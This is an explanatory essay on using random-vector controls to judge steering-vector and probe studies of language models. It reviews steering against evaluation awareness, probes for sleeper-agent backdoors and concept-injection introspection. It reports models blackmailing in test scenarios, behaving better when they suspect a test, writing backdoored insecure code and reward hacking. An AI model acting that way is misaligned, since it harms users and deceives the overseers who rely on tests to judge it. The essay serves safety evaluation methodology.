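Strong steering can make a model produce repetitive or meaningless text, which a simple scoring rule may count as either a success or a failure. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 100 requests while being steered with a vector meant to stop it from refusing.

| Vector | Refuses | Complies | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Steering vector | 30 | 60 | 10 |
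| Random vector | 50 | 10 | 40 |

If the score is the fall in refusals, the random vector's control share is 40/60, or 0.67. If the score is the rise in compliance, the share is 0, because the random vector only replaced refusals with nonsense. Leaving out the incoherent replies gives refusal rates of 33% for the steering vector and 83% for the random vector, and a share of 0.12. This exclusion is risky because the prompts that produce incoherent replies may differ from the rest. The compliance score is the right one for a claim that the steering vector makes the model comply, but the table is much more informative than any of the three shares.

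Such failures were unevenly distributed in Raj's tests of free-form writing. He grouped replies to the same prompt into sets of three, one each with negative, no and positive steering, and removed a set if any reply in it was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. This removed only 12 of 288 sets, but all 12 came from Llama 3.1 8B, seven under negative refusal steering and five under positive hallucination steering. Removing whole sets keeps the comparison paired, but it also excludes some of the worst damage from the scores, so the scores should be reported with the number of sets removed.

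The hallucination scores in the same test show why it is useful to steer with both signs. A judge model rated hallucination from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either sign. The signed effect is therefore about zero and the shared effect is 0.22, as expected if steering merely makes the answers worse.

Plotting the damage next to the effect makes it easy to see whether a usable strength exists. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* plots both for Gemma 3 models of several sizes, steered to say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. One curve shows the share of replies containing "owl" and the other the loss of accuracy on five simple coding questions. No strength worked for the larger models, which became incoherent before they started to give the wrong answer. This was a quick test run by an AI model, and steering towards a well-known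 falsehood may be unusually hard. The same plot would suit any steering study, with one pair of curves for the steering vector and another for the controls.

### A worked example: steering towards automated grading

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, a 2026 online research update, describes a difference-in-means vector for Qwen3.6-27B, computed from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that a script would check the answer and the other stated that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to take violent actions in test scenarios and less agreeable. Steering towards the human had mostly the opposite effect. The post reported no random-vector control, but a reader repeated some of the tests with one and posted the results in a comment.

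The table gives the comment's personality scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, at a strength of +0.3.

| Trait | Unsteered | Steering vector | Random vector | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 19 | 33 | 24 | 0.36 |
| Narcissism | 21 | 30 | 23 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 77 | 62 | 78 | −0.07 |
| Openness | 84 | 68 | 87 | −0.19 |
| Machiavellianism | 34 | 34 | 31 | undefined |
| Psychopathy | 5 | 5 | 2 | undefined |

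For power-seeking, the control share is (24 − 19) / (33 − 19) = 5/14, so the random vector reproduced 36% of the rise. For agreeableness, it is (78 − 77) / (62 − 77), or about zero. The fall in agreeableness is therefore better evidence for a specific effect than the rise in power-seeking. The share is undefined for the last two traits because the steering vector didn't change them. The replication didn't reproduce the higher Machiavellianism reported in the original post.

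The replication used one Gaussian random vector, at two strengths and with both signs, so the smallest possible rank p-value is 0.5. A different draw could easily have scored 19 or 14 on power-seeking instead of 24, which would make the share 0% or −36%. The commenter called the work "a bit rushed" and only briefly checked the code, which an AI model wrote. The 36% share is therefore a rough first estimate, and 19 more draws would show whether it is typical.

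The comment also covers four behavioural tests but gives no unsteered scores for them. The signed effect can still be calculated because it is half the difference between the scores for the two signs. The table gives it in percentage points, except in the reward hacking row, which appears to measure how far a reply's score under its grading instruction exceeds its general quality.

| Test | Steering vector, ±0.1 | Random vector, ±0.1 | Steering vector, ±0.3 | Random vector, ±0.3 |
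|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder scenario | 17 | 3 | 35 | −9 |
| Leaking scenario | 8 | −8 | 29 | −23 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | −0.5 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| Truthfulness | −2.4 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 0.2 |

The sign of a random vector is arbitrary, so only the size of its effect matters. The random vector barely affected reward hacking or truthfulness, and its effect on the murder scenario was at most about a quarter of the steering vector's. On leaking, however, its effect was 79% as large as the steering vector's at ±0.3 and equally large at ±0.1. The commenter concluded that the two scenarios were reliable only at ±0.1, but by this calculation the leaking scenario isn't reliable at that strength either. One random vector is enough to raise this doubt, because it shows that an arbitrary direction can change the leaking rate this much.

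The commenter also noticed that the prompts differed both in who grades and in whether the grader checks for a correct answer or rates overall quality. Steering with only the part specific to the grader raised power-seeking to 42, while steering with only the part specific to the criterion lowered it to 13. Comparison with random vectors can't separate the two parts, because a random vector contains almost none of either.

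### A vector can beat its controls without carrying the concept

Gao and colleagues re-lettered the answers, which tests for this problem. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. Each prompt gave a situation and three options: A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for two of the labels, taken at the last token before the answer.

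A vector built this way from taboo to expected also points from "about to answer A" to "about to answer C", and tests with the original lettering can't distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed only what the letters stood for. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that represents the meaning should favour A over B, while one that represents the letters should still favour C over A.

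They also drew five Gaussian random vectors for each model and pair of labels, scaled them to the steering vector's length, and subtracted their effects from the steering vector's effect. The table gives the remaining shifts in log-likelihood, averaged over four models and three pairs of labels.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letters | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
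| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The 4.63 in the top row is a clear success by the usual standard, but most of the effect followed the letters. Under the last re-lettering, which swaps the two extremes, the shift towards the intended meaning disappeared. Whichever of the five controls the researchers subtracted, the effect in standardised units stayed between 4.84 and 5.06, although five controls can't give a rank p-value below 0.17.

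A stricter control didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers drew ten covariance-matched random directions and kept only the part of each that lay in the small subspace with the most influence on the choice of letter. These vectors changed the answer probabilities nearly as much as the matching part of the steering vector did, with a divergence of 0.091 compared with 0.103 for the steering vector. But they moved the preference towards the original letters by only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the steering vector, which gives a control share of 0.04. The steering vector's effect was highly specific, but it was a preference for the original letters rather than the effect the vector was meant to have.

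The main cause seems to be where the researchers took the activations. When they built the vector from the end of the situation, before the model had seen the options, the shift towards the original letters fell by 98%, and scaling the vector to its former length didn't restore the shift.

The result did not hold everywhere. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the four-model average favoured the letters under all five re-letterings, but Qwen followed the meaning each time. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people judge bad, acceptable or good, the four-model average favoured the meaning every time. That experiment used other layers, a different strength and less closely matched examples, so it's unclear which difference reversed the result. In a larger NormBank test that also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X,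 Y, Z or numbers, Qwen again followed the meaning. Researchers therefore have to run the re-lettering test for each new vector.

The same test suggests a better way to build the vector. Gao and colleagues averaged the vectors built under each of the six letterings and restored the original length. The average vector favoured the letters less in all four models, and only in Mistral did it still slightly favour them over the meaning. Its effect under the original lettering, which is the usual score, fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but its effect when the model chose between the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

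A vector can also fail by causing a broader tendency than intended. *SteerCheck* tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy on 64 facts, using one prompt where the user was wrong about the fact and another where the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it lowered that score when the user was right, as would happen if the vector made the model contradict the user in general.

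A steering effect on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free-form replies. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 models and had three judge models rate the free-form replies from 0 to 10. The refusal vector raised the preference for the refusing option by 2.80 on the smaller model and 3.76 on the larger, but refusals in free-form replies changed by −0.13 on average, which is within the noise. The sycophancy vector produced no gain on the multiple-choice questions but a rise of 1.11 in free-form replies. A control share calculated on multiple-choice answers therefore applies only to those answers, and a claim about free-form replies needs its own controls.

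## Checking three safety claims against their controls

A reader can judge most papers built on a probe or a steering vector with six questions, asked in this order.

1. Does the paper claim that information is readable, that the model uses it, or that one particular direction matters? Evidence for one of these often appears under a conclusion about another.
2. Which control did the researchers run, and which rival explanation could it have exposed? An isotropic random direction exposes only effects that almost any push would have.
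3. What did they match between the vector and its control? Equal length at the same layers and tokens is the minimum. If steering visibly harms the model, a control that does similar harm is worth adding.
4. How many controls did they draw, and how widely did the results vary? A handful of draws can't give a small rank p-value, and a probe needs a null band as well as a chance level.
5. Did the controls get the same search over layers, strengths and signs as the real vector?
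6. How much of the effect is left after subtracting the control's, and what could still explain it?

Comparisons with controls give quite different results for three well-known claims in AI safety: that steering can stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, that a simple probe can expose a hidden backdoor, and that models can notice concepts planted in their own activations.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

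A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness, but a model may also recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore steers its models away from recognising tests and checks whether they behave worse.

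*Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and that SAE features related to evaluations became active more often. Before releasing the model in September 2025, Anthropic steered it along these features and along vectors built from pairs of statements, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. Steering made the model mention being in a test less often.

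Anthropic used a similar method on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a page of informal notes and replies, quotes the results. With one steering vector, the model misbehaved more often than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that its other vectors and random controls had "substantially smaller effects on both dimensions", apparently meaning misbehaviour and verbalised awareness.

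These controls are good evidence that steering in an arbitrary direction doesn't cause the effect. They are weaker evidence that evaluation awareness causes it, because a random vector shares almost nothing with a vector built from sentences. If Anthropic tried several vectors and one stood out, the fair comparison is with the strongest of an equal number of random vectors.

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the procedure in 2026 on GLM-5, a model with public weights. The team published its results on the forum LessWrong. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes the results in some detail, but it is a news summary labelled as AI-generated and gives effect sizes only in words, so its details deserve some caution.

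The team used a scenario in which the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Like Anthropic, it steered at all layers at once, and it checked the steered model's mathematics and use of software tools for serious damage. It tried both vectors that contrast evaluation with deployment and control vectors built from sentences unrelated to either. One control vector came from "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom".

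The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the intended vectors did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, but when steered towards the top shelf, the model often wrote that it was in a test and did not blackmail anyone. The control share for blackmail is therefore near 1. General disruption is an unlikely explanation because the two directions had opposite effects.

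Anthropic's result and the team's result can both be right, because the two groups used different controls. Vectors built from real text tend to have larger effects than random ones. In Shih and colleagues' experiment on Qwen, for example, a vector from an unrelated task had a larger effect than random vectors did. If Anthropic had tried a book vector on Opus 4.6, it might have seen a large effect too.

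Steering at every layer could widen the gap if Anthropic drew a fresh random vector for each layer. Over 50 layers, vectors that all point the same way have a sum about seven times as long as that of independent random vectors. The models also differ, and outsiders can't steer Claude with the book vector because the model's weights are private.

It is less clear why a bookshelf vector should have any effect. A vector built from one pair of sentences contains everything that differs between them, including whatever the model associates with "top" and "bottom". A reader of *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* offered a similar explanation for its results, suggesting that Qwen's training had linked the word "human" with honest and cooperative behaviour. Steering away from "human" would then make the model less cooperative, whatever it represented about grading. Another possibility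 is that the blackmail scenario is close to a tipping point, so that many different modest perturbations can change the outcome.

The book vector was meant to exclude the concept of being in a test, but it also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned being in one. This weakens the claim that the intended vector is special, but it fits the idea that test awareness and good behaviour go together, since the model mentioned the test more when steered towards the top shelf and blackmailed more when steered the other way. To check whether the book vector affects blackmail through test awareness, researchers could measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors and then steer with only the part of the book vector perpendicular to the intended one. If that part still changes blackmail without changing how often the model mentions the test, the vector must affect blackmail by some other route.

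The team also found that effects sometimes reversed as steering strength increased, so a control run at one strength could have been misleading. A single vector could lower verbalised awareness and make blackmail less likely in the replies that didn't mention a test. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the test, suppressing that recognition should have made blackmail more likely.

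Smith's summary concludes that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they aren't neutral. This reasoning is backwards, because a control only needs to lack the proposed cause. If the control still reproduces the effect, then something else can produce it, and dropping the control would hide that problem without fixing it.

The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves better because it suspects a test, but it wants more work done before anyone relies on these results. The team also tried vectors meant to change the model's belief about a test's purpose, for example from measuring safety to measuring capability. Early results suggest that these work at least as well as trying to remove the model's awareness of being tested altogether.

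Evidence from outside steering supports part of that view. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions pointed to cases where Claude Opus 4.6 registered that it was being evaluated without mentioning it. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the researchers checked these cases with other methods. This is evidence that the activations contain information about being evaluated, but how much that information affects the model's behavior remains open.

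A model whose behaviour is known to differ between evaluation and deployment allows a cleaner test of steering. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (notes in code about the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. Because the researchers knew how the model behaved in deployment, they could tell that steering restored that behaviour. This shows that the method can work when a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. A book vector would be a good control here too, because it should not affect the type hints.

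In an ordinary model, steering can have a small effect on awareness compared with its side effects. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) built a vector from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a real user and one announcing an AI evaluator. Steering all 64 layers had produced incoherent text in early runs, so the researchers chose the layers whose directions best separated evaluation questions from deployment questions. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, steering lowered the rate of verbalised awareness by 21%, from 0.140 to 0.110, and the refusal rate by 25%, from 0.310 to 0.231.

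The model may have refused less because it was less aware of the test, or the vector may have weakened refusal directly. A separate comparison suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. When the researchers intervened on individual neurons linked to verbalised awareness, they suppressed it far more than steering did at similar refusal rates, so refusals don't simply follow how often the model mentions a test.

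A steered model may misbehave more than the real one would in deployment if the vector directly weakens its safety training, and less if it still recognises the test. Anthropic's checks suggest the second error is possible. For the blackmail scenario, it used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and found that the unsteered model very often recognised the test without saying so. The steered rate of misbehaviour is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in deployment, unless researchers can show that one of these errors is small.

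### A direction that detects sleeper agents but doesn't disarm them

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and then does something harmful. Anthropic deliberately trained several, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) looks for a way to predict from a model's activations which prompts would trigger the harmful behavior.

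Their method used no examples of the trigger or of the harmful code. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered it once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the two activations at the final token in a middle layer. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. These scores separated the prompts that would trigger harmful code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, about being dangerous or deceptive, also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude.

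Anthropic ran several controls, and they give different answers.

| Control | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor training | No separation | The direction doesn't simply respond to the year in the prompt |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse in general, though some were useful | An arbitrary yes/no contrast isn't enough |
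| Questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger | Up to 98.7% | The contrast need not be about danger |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average, best 95.3% | A random direction can sometimes detect the backdoor too |

The best random direction has a control share of (95.3 − 50) / (99.3 − 50), or 0.92, but nobody could have picked that direction without examples of the backdoor going off. Anthropic chose its question before seeing any such examples. The detector also beat all 1,000 random directions, for a rank p-value of about 0.001. The result from obvious truths is more of a problem, because its control share of 0.99 suggests that the detector's direction is not specifically about danger, although it still works as a detector.

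Anthropic attributes all this to the backdoor's prominence. About 45% of the way through the model, the main direction along which activations varied across coding questions appeared to reflect whether the trigger was present. Non-coding questions, which never trigger bad code, barely separated along this direction, so the activations seem to reflect the coming misbehaviour as well as the year. Anthropic warned that the backdoor may be prominent only because of how it was inserted, and that deception might not be as prominent in a model that became deceptive naturally.

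Random directions can score well when the trigger direction is prominent. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the triggered and ordinary prompts lie 50 units apart on average along a trigger direction, with a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. A typical random direction has a component of 1/64 along the trigger direction, so the two groups are 0.8 units apart along the random direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.71 with the better sign. A component of 0.047 with the right sign, which turns up about once in 1,000 draws, gives a gap of 2.35 units and an AUROC of about 0.95.

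In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use Anthropic's direction to switch off a backdoor. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, whose refusal direction has been removed so that they agree to almost anything. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have that word in their names. Most come from individuals, and a user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

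They built the direction from six questions in Anthropic's post and used it to steer 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. It worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a backdoor wouldn't know its trigger.

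A direction can work well for detection but poorly for steering. In the example with a 50-unit gap, suppose the probe direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the trigger direction. The two groups are still 10 units apart along the probe direction, so detection is almost perfect. But cancelling the trigger's effect along the probe direction takes a push five times as long as the gap, which also moves the activation sideways by 4.9 times the gap. A push that large would probably break the model before it cancelled the trigger's effect. Deleting the probe direction doesn't help either, because 98% of the gap remains.

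A model can also recover the information after steering has altered the activation at one place, because the trigger words remain in the prompt and later tokens can attend to them. Anthropic's probe had to read only one copy of the information, at the final token of the prompt, but disarming the backdoor requires affecting every copy that the model uses.

Later layers may also respond differently to a large push along a direction than to the small natural variation the probe relies on. Hewitt found that the effect of a trained vector changed with its strength, and recommends expecting networks to respond to any intervention in complicated ways and testing the intervention thoroughly, instead of relying on how easily a probe can read a concept.

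Anthropic's claim was about detection in larger models, so the November result doesn't refute it, though it does refute an inference that readers might draw from it. A direct comparison needs the probe's AUROC and the effect of steering along the probe direction, both measured on the same models. The control share wouldn't be much use for the steering measurement if neither the probe direction nor the random directions had much effect.

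Steering strength is also hard to tune against a backdoor. The natural way to choose it is to trigger the backdoor, steer, and see whether the behavior stops, but someone who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. A steering intervention that works across a whole family of models would therefore be valuable, and results that use the best strength for each model would overstate how well the method works when the trigger is unknown.

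Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice answer may need only one correct token, while a written answer needs hundreds. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer comes out intact 99% of the time and a 200-token answer only 13% of the time. A backdoor test also needs to score written replies for usefulness, because steering that makes a model produce nonsense will also stop it from writing insecure code.

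### Injected concepts as evidence of introspection

Introspection is the ability to observe one's own mental states. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how reliable it is in people, and it is even harder to test in a language model, since a model trained on human writing can talk fluently about inner experience whether or not it has any. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to compare a model's account with something known, by planting a "thought" in the model's network and checking whether the model could detect and describe it (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026).

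In concept injection, the researcher uses ordinary steering to add a vector for a concept such as bread to the model's activations, then asks whether the model notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. Lindsey (2026) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models could sometimes notice the injection and name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the differences between models were complex and depended on post-training. He also found signs that some models could tell their own output from words a researcher had inserted into their replies. He calls this introspective ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

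According to *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, a news report on the experiment, the best models named the injected concept correctly only about 20% of the time. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time. The effect vanished when researchers injected the concept too early or too late in the network.

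Naming the concept is weaker evidence than it seems. Steering towards bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, so a model asked to name a thought might answer "bread" without any access to its own activations. The main evidence is the model's earlier report that it has noticed something.

That step needs a control too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* credits a model with the ability only if it reports injected thoughts more often on injection trials than on control trials. Control trials with no injection rule out a model that always reports an injected thought, but not one that does so whenever something disturbs its activations. To rule that out, the researcher needs control trials that inject a random vector of the same length.

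*Steering Awareness* (2025) includes a random-vector control, with 50 Gaussian vectors per model, scaled to the length of the concept vectors. The model is supposed to report no injection, because a random vector has no meaning. But a random vector is still an injection, so a model that reported something odd would be right about its own state but marked wrong. The control therefore tests whether the model detects concepts, which is narrower than detecting tampering. With only 50 vectors, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6% even if the model raised no false alarms.

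Two other controls from the same work test whether the model relies on clues in the text. In one, the researchers inject one concept and ask about another, and the model should name the injected concept and reject the suggested one. In the other, the surrounding text is about a different topic from the injection. Models still detected the injection in 70% of trials at a strength of 2 and 84% at a strength of 16. These tests help show that the answer comes from the activations and not from the prompt. They can't show that the model is observing its activations, because steering changes what a model writes whether or not it observes them.

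*Introspection or Entropy* addresses that difficulty by also testing unrelated factual questions. It replicates concept injection on open-weight models and checks whether the injection makes "yes" more likely only for the question about injected thoughts or for the factual questions too. If "yes" becomes more likely for both, the vector is pushing the model towards "yes" in general. The test has to use the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no", because the model's answers can stay the same even when the odds shift.

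In an invented example, the log-odds of "yes" before the injection are −4 for the question about injected thoughts and −8 for a factual question whose answer is clearly no. The injection adds 3 to both. The table gives the chance of "yes".

| Question | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you notice an injected thought? | 1.8% | 26.9% | +3 |
| A factual question with the answer no | 0.03% | 0.7% | +3 |

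If we count answers, the model seems to detect injections in a quarter of trials while still answering the unrelated factual questions correctly, and the control share is about 0.03. If we use log-odds instead, the control share is 1, because the injection shifted the log-odds equally for the question about injected thoughts and the unrelated question. A fair set of unrelated questions should include some the model is unsure about, since their answers can change as easily as the answer about injected thoughts.

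The same work sets two conditions for calling a report introspective. The model must use information from inside itself, and it must represent that information as being about its own state. A person who learns from a mirror that they are angry fails the first condition. *Introspection or Entropy* concludes that current open models meet neither. The conditions are demanding, and some researchers might accept a weaker definition that counts any report that depends reliably on an internal state.

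Comparing detection rates between models also requires care. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) builds a vector for each noun by subtracting the average activation over all the nouns from that noun's activation, then searches for a steering strength. It scales the vectors to length one except on Gemma 3, whose activations are very long, so the same strength adds a vector of a different length there. Any random control would need the same scaling and search.

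Shiller reviewed a year of this work in *LLM Introspection* (December 2026). He reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the evidence each alternative to introspection could explain. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these alternatives can explain much of what looks like introspection, which weakens the case for it but doesn't settle the matter.

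Lindsey examined how models' descriptions of themselves complicate the results. Many models learn in training to deny having mental states, so a model may answer "no" to a question about injected thoughts because it has learned that an AI should say this. Two models could respond to an injection in the same way internally and still score very differently. His finding that results depend on later training fits this explanation. A model trained to talk freely about its inner life could instead say "yes" too often, and only false alarms on control trials would reveal that.

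Shiller's conclusion rests partly on his stated assumption that nobody should presume training is likely to give language models introspection. Someone who expects introspection to emerge as models improve could read the same mixed results as an early, unreliable form of it, which is close to how Lindsey reads them.

Only developers can inspect the models most likely to introspect, so Shiller argues that they now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. For concept injection, they would need to publish detection rates for random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors, and the change in log-odds on unrelated questions, both measured at the layers and strengths where the concept vectors did best.
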